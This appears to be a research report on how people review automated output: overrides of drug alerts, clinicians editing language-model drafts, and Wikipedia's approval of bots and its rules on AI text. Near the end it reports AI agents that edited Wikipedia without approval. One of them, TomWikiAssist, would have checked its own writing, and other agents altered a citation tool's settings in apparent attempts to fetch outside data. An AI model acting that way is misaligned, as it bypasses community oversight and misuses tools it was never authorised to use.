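When nine in ten alerts are useless, a doctor who reviews them carefully will still override about 90% of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts should change the order. The doctor acts on 80 of those 100 and, by mistake, on 20 of the 900 false alarms. She overrides the other 900 alerts, and 880 of those overrides, or 98%, are right.

But a colleague who overrides all 1,000 alerts without reading them is also right 90% of the time, so the share of overrides that are appropriate has the same weakness as the approval rate.

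In many studies, pharmacists or physicians have reviewed patients' records to judge whether overrides were appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the appropriate share ranged from 29% to 100%. The results varied partly because each research team wrote its own criteria, but the type of alert also mattered a great deal. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings and 2% for suggestions to substitute a drug because of poor kidney function.

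An alert can also be correct and still not worth acting on. A doctor may know that two drugs interact but prescribe both because the patient needs them, and plan to monitor blood tests. In one study in the 2006 review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of physicians' overrides of valid alerts. The reasons doctors enter for overrides are less reassuring, because "will monitor" is among the most common and a doctor can select it with one click and never follow up.

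These studies mostly judge the overrides and leave out the alerts that doctors accepted, so they don't give the equivalent of a catch rate. They do allow a ceiling on it. Let r be the share of alerts that clinicians override and a the share of those overrides that are appropriate. Then r × (1 − a) of all alerts deserved action and didn't get it, while at most 1 − r deserved action and got it. The share of deserving alerts that clinicians acted on is therefore no higher than

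(1 − r) ÷ [(1 − r) + r × (1 − a)].

The first two columns below come from Poly and colleagues and cover intensive care units at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017. The last column is calculated with the formula.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Deserving alerts acted on, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 54% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 33% |
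| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 19% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 2.3% | 14.3% | 98% |

The ceilings are rough because the reviewers judged only selected kinds of alert within each type, including 41 dose overrides and 21 overrides of warnings about older patients. Reviewers judged 82% of the interaction-alert overrides appropriate, but clinicians could still have ignored two-thirds of the interaction alerts that mattered. As the last row shows, the same staff accepted almost every warning about older patients while dismissing nearly everything else, so it is unlikely that they had simply stopped reading alerts. They possibly accepted these warnings because they were more specific to the person being treated.

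Reviewers may judge more overrides appropriate because the alerts have become worse, rather than because clinicians' judgement has improved. This happened with the kidney alerts. In the same hospital's intensive care units between 2009 and 2011, clinicians overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 27% of those overrides appropriate. In the later period, clinicians overrode 97%, and 87.5% of those overrides were judged appropriate. In between, the hospital had replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial product that produced about five times as many alerts overall. Many of the new kidney alerts were trivial warnings about electrolytes such as potassium.

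Inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm to patients. Researchers followed 1,636 overrides in these units after which the patient received the drug, and 56 preceded a possible or definite injury from it. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, and the sixfold difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. Many of the injuries were changes on a heart tracing, and only four were definitely due to the drug. Giving a risky drug can be the right decision and still harm the patient, and the rates imply that about three-quarters of the injuries followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common.

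The most extreme case is a hospital where clinicians overrode all 42,195 kidney alerts between May 2017 and April 2018. Most of these alerts suggested a change of dose. Reviewers examined a sample of 300 and judged that only 12.5% of the alerts were appropriate, and that 90.5% of the overrides were. By the test for rubber-stamping set out earlier, the clinicians showed no discrimination, because they dismissed useful and useless alerts at the same rate, even though most of their overrides were right. If the sample was typical, they wrongly dismissed about 3,500 dose alerts that year.

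Some hospitals have a second check on overrides, which gives another way to estimate how many were wrong. In the hospital with the "very severe" alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. This suggests that most of the overrides were harmless, unless the pharmacists had also got used to finding nothing wrong.

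### Overload or habituation

Hospital staff usually blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two problems. One is overload, where so many alerts arrive that a busy person can't pick out the few that matter. Another is habituation, where people respond less and less to a prompt that keeps recurring, even if the number of prompts is manageable. A hospital with an overload problem should remove useless alerts, while one with a habituation problem might do better to change how alerts look or retire old ones.

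Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the two, using records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013. They included about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them, but accepted almost none of the drug alerts.

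For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, on average, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more.

Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it the first time overrode 52%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians have often already decided the matter when they see a repeat, so it is not surprising that they often give the same answer. At the museum, the equivalent would be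 a model that proposes 1874 again whenever it finds another copy of the obituary.

By contrast, clinicians who saw more patients or held more visits accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues. This is a little surprising, because researchers often attribute complacency in experiments to competing tasks. But annual totals are a crude measure of how busy a clinician is when an alert appears, and the records didn't cover interruptions or time pressure.

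Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six new reminders, each in use for at least six months. If clinicians were habituating, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 did this, and the fall was probably seasonal, because patients who come in later in the season are more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then slowly declined, and three had no clear trend.

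The researchers concluded that the evidence did not support desensitisation, their word for habituation. That seems right for these six reminders, but it doesn't rule out habituation more generally. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Monthly averages would also hide a drop within the first few days. Ancker and colleagues themselves cite contrary evidence that responses to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors may have tired of the alerts or run short of suitable patients.

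A larger problem is that the study measured how often clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they were right to. If the extra reminders were less useful, clinicians who received more of them should have accepted a smaller share, so calibrated trust would produce the same numbers as overload. In one earlier chart review, reviewers did identify which overrides of interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is consistent with useless alerts making people miss useful ones, though the review was small.

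Across hospitals, however, the 2006 review found no relation between how many alerts a system produced and what share clinicians overrode, perhaps because few studies reported both. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians within one network, which removes many differences between hospitals, but the clinicians still differed in other ways. Nurse practitioners, for example, accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians (0.9% versus 0.2%). The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may defer to the software more because they have less training in pharmacology.

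Timing may explain some overrides that look like fatigue or carelessness. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a record for a specific purpose and dismissing an unrelated alert because it wasn't a priority at that moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appears if a doctor opens that task before the pharmacist has finished their part, when the doctor can't usefully respond.

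If these findings apply to people approving proposals, a long queue of useful proposals may do less damage than a short one full of trivial or repeated changes. An organisation could easily reduce the repetition by stopping the model from resubmitting proposals that a reviewer has rejected, unless there is new evidence.

### Attempts to make alerts work

Hospitals have tried sorting alerts by severity, a practice called tiering, so that serious ones stand out. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all alike. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100%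 and 34%.

Compliance was 100% at the hospital with tiers because it blocked those orders outright. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative because clinicians could still override them. Compliance with these was again higher at the hospital with tiers, at 29% against 10%. But the two hospitals also differed in their staff and software, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to the tiers.

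Simply labelling alerts may backfire. When van der Sijs and her colleagues added a seriousness level to each alert's text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. The labels may have helped them recognise minor alerts quickly, in which case the extra overriding might be an improvement, but we can't tell from an override count alone.

A hard stop is an alert that prevents an order from going through. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a nearly absolute one against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the hard stop or a control group. They counted a response as successful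 if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group.

The trial nevertheless ended early, because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the two drugs immediately. A delayed antibiotic can be as dangerous as an interaction, even if four patients are few beside 111 abandoned orders. The trial also counted every abandoned order as a success, including orders for drugs that the patient needed. In the terms used for proposals, the hard stop added rejections, some of them false. A museum that made approval very difficult would probably also get more false rejections, though with less serious consequences.

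Most recent projects try to remove useless alerts instead. It is often obvious where to start. In the hospital with the "very severe" alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for almost half of them. Another common cause is software that looks for interactions over too long a period, so it can warn about drugs whose effects no longer overlap. *Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) describes a project at the University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, that replaced fixed periods with customised ones. The project measured the number of alerts per 100 prescriptions, which is a fair test of whether the burden fell but doesn't show whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

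Override rates can also fall after such projects without clinicians becoming more attentive. After one hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, but the removal of those alerts could explain the whole drop. Suppose the pharmacists had been receiving 1,000 alerts, overriding 930 and accepting 70. If the hospital had removed 500 that they always overrode, they would have overridden 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. The project would still have saved them 500 interruptions.

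Removing alerts is also difficult. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 interaction alerts that clinicians frequently overrode, and found limited opportunities to turn them off safely across the hospital. A surgeon may learn something from an alert that is useless to a heart specialist. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies had examined patient outcomes, so the evidence for most of these remedies shows how clinicians responded to alerts rather than whether patients' health improved.

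### Doctors approving drafted replies

More recently, hospitals have begun to use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages. The clinician can send the draft, edit it, or write their own reply. Reviewing these drafts is much closer to reviewing the museum's queue than responding to an alert is, because a clinician who approves a draft is accepting what a machine wrote.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a language model's draft, and telling the model how to change its draft. Three doctors answered each question, each in a different way. When they could edit directly, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (24%).

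The doctors did catch some plain mistakes. Two of them saw, under different conditions, a draft that wrongly said surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and both corrected it. Another noticed that the model recommended six hours without food before surgery, when two would do. But doctors reported that they often let advice stand if it was "not completely wrong". One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but left unchanged a draft that recommended one.

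Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, still rated the answers that began as drafts as more accurate and more complete than those written unaided. They rated 14 of the 144 unaided answers as harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those changed by instruction. The study doesn't show what share of the wrong drafts the doctors caught, because it didn't establish how many of the original drafts were wrong.

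The timings suggest why doctors left so many drafts unchanged. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average and editing one took 50, so the time saved all came from drafts that the doctors did not change. Judging by the averages, these took about 21 seconds each, which is long enough to read some 60 words but leaves little time to consider them. Doctors changed more drafts when they could instruct the model (51 instead of 34), even though this took longer, and they rated it as less demanding than typing. With nine doctors this could be chance, but it fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people rejected slightly fewer figures when they had to type in a correction.

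In the real clinics studied, people use far fewer of the drafts, and most clinicians do not approve everything they see. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff saw many drafts that nobody needed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low adoption in live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

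There is also some evidence that clinicians choose sensibly which drafts to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied drafts written at Stanford's hospitals and clinics between October 2024 and January 2025. Drafts that clinicians used contained an average of 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in unused drafts. But easy questions may both produce cleaner drafts and make clinicians more willing to use them, which would create a gap even without careful reading.

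The error counts are also rough, and they include faults such as a lack of empathy as well as bad medical advice. The researchers used a language model to find the errors, and on a test set of 100 messages its labels exactly matched a physician's only half the time. Most importantly, the researchers counted errors in the drafts before clinicians edited them. A clinician may have used part of a draft and deleted the mistake, so 0.27 is not the number of errors that reached patients, which none of these field studies reports.

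Doctors may also spend longer editing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The article describes a comparison of AI replies with real ones, drawing on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. If editing is that slow, the quicker options for a busy doctor are to ignore the draft or send it unchanged. Most now seem to ignore it, but better drafts would presumably lead more doctors to send them unchanged, so low usage today is weak evidence that clinicians will read drafts carefully later.

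Clinicians appear to correct more of the substance when they already know what the draft should contain. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 appointments, which software had drafted from the conversations between clinicians and patients. Edits most often concerned clinical facts such as tests and procedures ordered (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and much less often style (7.2%). The eye doctors, by contrast, mostly deleted material to shorten answers. A clinician who has just seen the patient can recognise a wrong symptom without looking anything up, just as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could draw on the call they had heard. However, the analysis covers only what clinicians changed, so it would not include a wrong symptom that nobody noticed.

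## How do wikis decide which bots may edit without review of each edit?

A bot is a program that edits a wiki through its own account, usually to do repetitive work such as repairing links or copying data. Bots have edited English Wikipedia since 2002, and they make most of the edits on Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to the Wikipedias. Volunteers could never check all of these edits in advance, so they examine the program and then let it edit without further approval.

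Approving a bot once takes much less time than reviewing each of its edits. If five people each spent an hour examining a bot that will make 100,000 edits, they would spend five hours in total, while checking every edit for ten seconds would take about 278 hours. But a careless approval of a bot can let in thousands of errors instead of one, so the results depend heavily on how well people examine the program and what happens if it later goes wrong.

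### From request to block

Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, anyone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia files a public request. The request must state precisely what the bot will do and link to discussions showing that other editors want this done. Any editor can ask questions or object. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers chosen by the community, makes the decision.

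A member of the group usually allows a short trial first. The operator must review the trial edits and repair any mistakes, and other editors can also inspect the edits and comment. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archived discussion of the policy, one editor said a typical trial was 50 or 100 edits.

A trial of that size reveals gross faults but can easily miss occasional ones. If a share p of a bot's edits are wrong, independently of one another, the chance that n trial edits include no errors is

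(1 − p)ⁿ.

A bot that gets 1% of its edits wrong has a 61% chance of a perfect trial of 50 edits and a 37% chance of a perfect trial of 100. These percentages assume that inspectors notice every mistake, so the real chance of missing the fault is higher. If the bot then makes 100,000 edits, it will introduce about 1,000 errors.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. A conventional bot usually makes the same mistake on the same kind of page, so a trial that deliberately includes awkward pages can reveal more than a random sample. Such a trial is less informative for a language model, which can treat two similar pages differently and may change when its supplier updates it.

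If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can assign rights to accounts) gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes. As a result, patrollers, the volunteers who check edits after publication, see fewer of the bot's edits when it starts working at full scale. Under the policy, operators should run most bots slowly enough for people to review the edits when necessary. By custom, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, which still allows 28,800 edits a day.

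The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does, including repairing its mistakes. Many bots have a stop button, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Editors can also ask the group to re-examine an approval, and the group may revoke it. New tasks usually need a new request, but small fixes don't.

Some work is off limits to most unsupervised bots. They should not correct spelling, for example, because a program can't reliably recognise a quotation or an unusual name. The policy makes exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no such mistakes, or if the community has agreed to let the task run unsupervised. Editors have accepted some false alarms from bots that remove vandalism.

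People can't avoid these rules by submitting a machine's edits themselves. If someone makes many edits quickly and introduces errors that an attentive person would have avoided, it doesn't matter under the policy whether a bot, a person using a script or an unaided person made them. The editor must stop or face a block. Someone who approves a model's suggestions on Wikipedia without reading them would be responsible for each one, and might have to request approval as a bot operator. This gives reviewers a reason to check the suggestions, but only if somebody notices the errors.

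### What happened to 681 requests

*Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) covers 683 requests to run bots on Wikidata, dating from October 2012 to July 2018. The community approved 600 of the 681 requests that were still available, or 88%. Wikidata's procedure resembles English Wikipedia's, and operators often have to make between 50 and 250 test edits.

About 70% of the approved tasks added data and 20% updated it. Wikipedia was by far the most common source. Only nine approved tasks involved adding references, which would have made the imported facts easier for people to check. The 81 other requests failed for these reasons:

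| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| Operator inactive or did not answer questions | 35 |
| Operator withdrew | 14 |
| Another bot or tool already did the task | 9 |
| No consensus in the community | 6 |
| Community did not trust the operator | 6 |
| Task not needed | 5 |
| Task did not need a bot flag | 3 |
| Request left blank | 2 |
| Against the bot policy | 1 |

Lack of consensus and distrust of the operator account for only 12 failures, less than 2% of all requests, but the recorded reasons for failure leave out some effective scrutiny. The request for Phenobot, which was to correct the names of species, formally failed because its operator stopped responding. By then editors had questioned its data source, found errors in its work and asked for its edits to be undone. Their discussion ran to 88 edits by 10 people.

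Most requests received much less attention. On average, five people took part, including whoever recorded the decision, and they made about ten edits to the page. Five people could be enough for a simple task if at least one of them examines the bot's work. WikiLovesESBot, which was to add facts about Spanish municipalities, gained nine supporters before anyone asked people more active on Wikidata to comment. One of those people looked at the bot's contributions and pointed out that it was blocked. Another noticed that somebody else was already doing the same task. The nine supporters had presumably liked the idea without examining the bot.

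Approval can become routine even when people approve programs instead of edits. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues found 24 approved requests whose task they could not identify, half of them because the description was extremely short or unclear. They suggest that the community trusted the operators, probably because of their record. That trust may have been sensible. Two employees of Wikimedia Sverige, a Swedish charity that supports the wikis, made 31 requests in 2017 to import items for different languages, and the community approved them all. After the first few, another long discussion would probably have revealed little unless the data had changed. English Wikipedia openly allows its approvals group to skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially if the group trusts the operator.

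The community approved 85 of the 109 requests that gave no clear source for their data (78%) and 515 of the other 572 (90%). This difference is consistent with people reading the requests, but it is weak evidence. Some of the tasks in the first group only moved pages and needed no source, and operators who write vague requests may also be slower to answer questions.

The study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bad bots. It did not follow the approved bots to see how many went on to make bad edits, so it can't establish how many of the 600 approvals were mistakes. It also doesn't show how many bad bots the trials improved before approval. Too much scrutiny can also drive operators away. The operator of ImplicatorBot withdrew after a discussion among 21 editors, saying he was "sick and tired of the bickering", even though the community insisted it needed the task done.

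### Articles that outnumber their editors

A bot can do what its community approved and still create more work than the community can handle. Rambot, one of the first large bots on English Wikipedia, turned American census data into short articles about towns. Errors in that data led to more than 2,000 defective articles that people had to deal with, according to reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public interest. A reviewer who checked the articles against the census data would have missed these errors, because they were in the data itself.

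The Volapük Wikipedia, written in a nineteenth-century constructed language with very few fluent speakers, took this much further. In 2007 Sérgio Meira, a linguist who edited there, used a program to create tens of thousands of short articles, mostly about towns, and the edition passed 100,000 articles. He hoped its sudden size would attract new contributors. Editors from other wikis objected that so few people could never maintain so many articles. They proposed closing the edition and, separately, deleting most of the bot's work, but both proposals failed.

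Lsjbot worked on an even larger scale. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish academic, designed it to write short articles from databases of species and places. By 2014 it had created about 2.7 million articles in Swedish and two Philippine languages, Cebuano and Waray. Reading each for one minute would take about 25 years of full-time work. Many of the articles on places came from GeoNames, a geographical database with known errors, such as duplicate entries. Swedish editors later deleted more than a million of the bot's articles. The Cebuano edition, which had far fewer active editors, kept most of its Lsjbot articles and became one of the largest Wikipedias.

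Supporters of such bots can fairly argue that a short article with a few correct facts is better than none, particularly in a language with few writers. The disagreement is partly about who will update the article when a town's population changes. A trial of 100 articles can show whether the program copies numbers correctly, but not whether anyone will still maintain two million articles ten years later.

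English Wikipedia now asks for approval of any large-scale creation of articles, whether automated or semi-automated. It never fixed a threshold for "large-scale", but editors did not oppose a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50". Most mass-created articles must also cite at least one independent source that covers the subject in depth. Alternatively, an operator can create small batches outside the main encyclopedia, and people can review each article before moving it in, so the pace depends on the available reviewers.

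### When ClueBot NG went down

Since 2010, ClueBot NG has undone edits to English Wikipedia that it classes as vandalism, using a neural network trained on past examples. Here the machine is the reviewer, and its operators face the choice of threshold that signal detection theory describes. They estimate that it would catch about 55% of vandalism if they allowed it to flag 0.25% of good edits by mistake, and about 40% if they allowed only 0.1%, leaving people to catch the rest.

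In *When the Levee Breaks*, R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker (2013) studied what happened when ClueBot NG stopped working, which it did four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During these outages, bad edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. Fewer were reverted quickly, but other editors and tools eventually reverted them.

This is encouraging evidence about complacency. In the flight experiments described earlier, people who relied on a steady automated system missed most of its failures. Wikipedia's patrollers kept finding vandalism after their most productive bot stopped working, though readers saw it for longer. Wikipedia also has several groups of reviewers, some watching all new edits and others only the articles they care about, so no single person had to notice the failure.

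The outages are limited evidence because the bot was less than a year old and many patrollers had learned their skills without it, which may be less true today. They also don't show how quickly people would notice a decline in the bot's accuracy, because a stopped bot is easier to notice than one that keeps running but makes more mistakes.

German Wikipedia does not let tools like ClueBot NG remove people's contributions on their own, reframe[Tech] reports. Its patrollers decide what to remove, and they use Huggle, which relies on the same kind of data as ClueBot NG, to help them judge whether an edit is vandalism.

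### Holding edits back until someone approves them

German Wikipedia also requires an experienced editor to approve changes by new and unregistered editors before most readers see them. It has used software called Flagged Revisions for this since 2008. Until a change is approved, logged-out readers see the last approved version of the article. English Wikipedia uses a lighter form of this system, called pending changes, on selected articles.

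On German Wikipedia, approval means only that the change contains no obvious vandalism. The German community considered a second level of approval for articles checked for accuracy, but never put it into general use. English Wikipedia also tells reviewers that they are not guaranteeing that an edit is correct. If a newcomer changed a painter's birth year from 1847 to 1874, a reviewer could approve the edit without opening a source and still follow the rules.

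This makes the work quick enough for volunteers to do in large numbers, but it also means a reviewer might catch 95% of vandalism and hardly any wrong dates. A catch rate is meaningful only for the errors that reviewers are supposed to look for. An organisation that tells the public that people have reviewed its content should therefore say what they checked for.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Chau Tran and colleagues, 2022) examined the software's effects using data from 17 Wikipedia editions. The software was very effective at keeping low-quality edits from readers. There was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most, and less harmful than critics had expected.

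Delay is the more obvious drawback of reviewing each edit. When English Wikipedians debated the system in January 2009, the press reported waits of up to three weeks on German Wikipedia. A backlog grows whenever edits arrive faster than people review them, even slightly. If 1,000 edits arrive each day and reviewers handle 970, nearly 11,000 will be waiting after a year. The community then has to recruit reviewers, exempt more editors or check less carefully. Of these, only less careful checking can't be detected from the size of the queue.

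### Rules for language models

English Wikipedia's bot procedure did not fit text written by language models well, because people paste it in through their own accounts. In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete some articles containing such text without the usual week of discussion. The rule covers pages with clear signs that nobody reviewed the model's output, such as references to works that do not exist or phrases like "up to my last training update".

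The rule is unusual because it tests directly for rubber-stamping. An administrator does not have to prove that the article's facts are wrong, because a person who had read the text would have removed the telltale phrase. But this catches only the most obvious cases, since better models leave fewer traces and anyone can delete a telltale phrase without checking the rest of the article.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted a stricter policy that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with limited exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had only barred people from generating new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Earlier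 attempts at broad rules had failed because the community was divided. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) quote the editor who proposed the ban as saying that "cautious optimism" had been turning into "genuine worry".

Both exceptions rely on a person checking the output. Editors can ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after review, as long as the model adds no content. They can also use one to help translate an article from another Wikipedia, but only if they are fluent in both languages (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These conditions seem well chosen because editors know what their own text was meant to say and fluent translators can compare the two versions, while many participants in the automation bias experiments lacked such knowledge.

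The conditions are also hard to enforce. A careful review and a careless one can leave identical text behind, and the policy sets no specific penalties, although repeated misuse can lead to a suspension. The ban may work mainly by reducing how much machine-written text arrives. (How people respond to individual machine suggestions on wikis is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

### AI agents that edit by themselves

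The ban came soon after a case that tested the older bot rules. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles, and patrollers flagged them as machine-written on 6 March. When asked, the account said it was an AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. According to its user page, it would verify the accuracy and sourcing of everything it added, so the same system would have both written and reviewed the text. An editor blocked the account. This required no new rule for agents, because Wikipedia's bot policy already allowed administrators to block accounts that perform automated tasks without approval.

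In a discussion that began in February and drew more than 36 participants, editors disagreed about whether the provision on bot-like editing covers agents, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Some argued that it already does. Others replied that editors wrote it for fast, large-scale editing, while an agent can edit at the same pace as a person. Bots need approval whatever their speed, however, so the harder problem may be recognising an agent that behaves like a person and doesn't identify itself.

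It is also unclear how the approvals group would assess a general-purpose agent if one applied. The group requires a precise description of the task and a trial that resembles the later work. An agent that chooses its own topics allows neither, though an operator could ask to use one for a single narrow job. In June 2026, Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales favored a more limited role, telling AFP that agents might usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

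Some agents have edited wikis without anyone seeking approval. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, said it had found such edits by agents that it believed OpenAI operated, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. English Wikipedia's policy lets operators make a very small number of such tests without approval, so the sandbox edits may matter less than a few others that changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes those were potentially malicious attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.

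Undeclared bots have edited Wikidata for years. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues cite a 2018 study that traced more than a million edits, previously attributed to people, to unidentified bots. A bot whose operator never files a request bypasses the approval procedure, so patrollers and the foundation's security staff have to find it.

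## Do wiki editors accept everything a machine suggests?

When a community approves a bot, it agrees in advance to edits that nobody has seen. In Wikipedia's "Add a link" task, by contrast, a person decides on every change the software proposes. The Wikimedia Foundation built the task for people who have just opened an account. An algorithm proposes linking a word or phrase in one article to another article. The newcomer accepts, rejects or skips the link, usually does the same for a few more, and saves the edit. The edit goes live at once, though a patroller may later revert it.

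The Wikimedia Foundation started with links partly because a bad link does less damage than a bad reference or picture. According to its *Growth/Personalized first day/Structured tasks/Add a link*, it expected about 75% of the suggestions to be worth adding. A stricter setting would have raised that figure but produced fewer suggestions. About a quarter of the suggestions would therefore be wrong, a far higher share than in most of the museum examples, so a newcomer who accepts everything would add a lot of bad links, while one who pays attention would soon find something to reject.

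### What newcomers accepted

The task launched on 27 May 2021 on the Arabic, Bengali, Czech and Vietnamese Wikipedias. The figures below run to 14 June. "Established" users had registered before the launch. A session ends when a user has gone through an article's suggestions.

| | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 825 | 2,248 |
| Accepted | 72.4% | 65.1% |
| Rejected | 15.2% | 26.5% |
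| Skipped | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| Users who accepted everything | 31 of 96 | 10 of 64 |
| The same, among users with five or more sessions | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| Link edits reverted within 48 hours | 28 of 290 (9.7%) | 49 of 958 (5.1%) |

So most people did not accept everything. New users accepted 72.4% of suggestions, close to the roughly 75% a perfect reviewer would have accepted. But someone accepting suggestions at random at the same rate would have let in about 149 of the roughly 206 bad links. New users rejected only 125 suggestions, so rejections alone stopped at most about 61% of the bad links. The total share kept out could be higher, because skipping a suggestion also keeps the link out.

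The reasons people gave for rejecting links are better evidence of judgment. In January and February 2022, newcomers gave "almost everyone knows what it is" as the reason for about 53% of their rejections, and for about a quarter they said that the link led to the wrong article. Both objections are sensible, and the second is hard to raise honestly without looking at the linked article. But users picked the reason from a short list, which they could do as carelessly as a doctor can click "will monitor".

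The Wikimedia Foundation's *Add a link* counts the users who accepted every suggestion, because they might not be "applying judgment". About a third of new users did so, but many of them may have seen only a few suggestions. If each suggestion has a 75% chance of being good, a perfect reviewer who sees four will accept all four 32% of the time. New users averaged between eight and nine suggestions each, though a few busy people probably raised that average. Some of the users who accepted everything were presumably careless, but the count doesn't show how many.

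### Did practice sharpen their judgment?

None of the six new users with five or more sessions accepted every suggested link. The foundation's analysts concluded that people who keep going start to reject or skip links "as needed". That is possible, since someone who has seen two or three absurd suggestions may well look harder at the next one.

However, six people are too few to establish this. If the true share of such users among regulars were still 32%, a group of six would include none of them about 10% of the time. The careless users may also have left. Someone who accepts a few suggestions out of curiosity and never returns counts among the 96 but not the six, so the regulars would look more selective even if nobody had learned anything.

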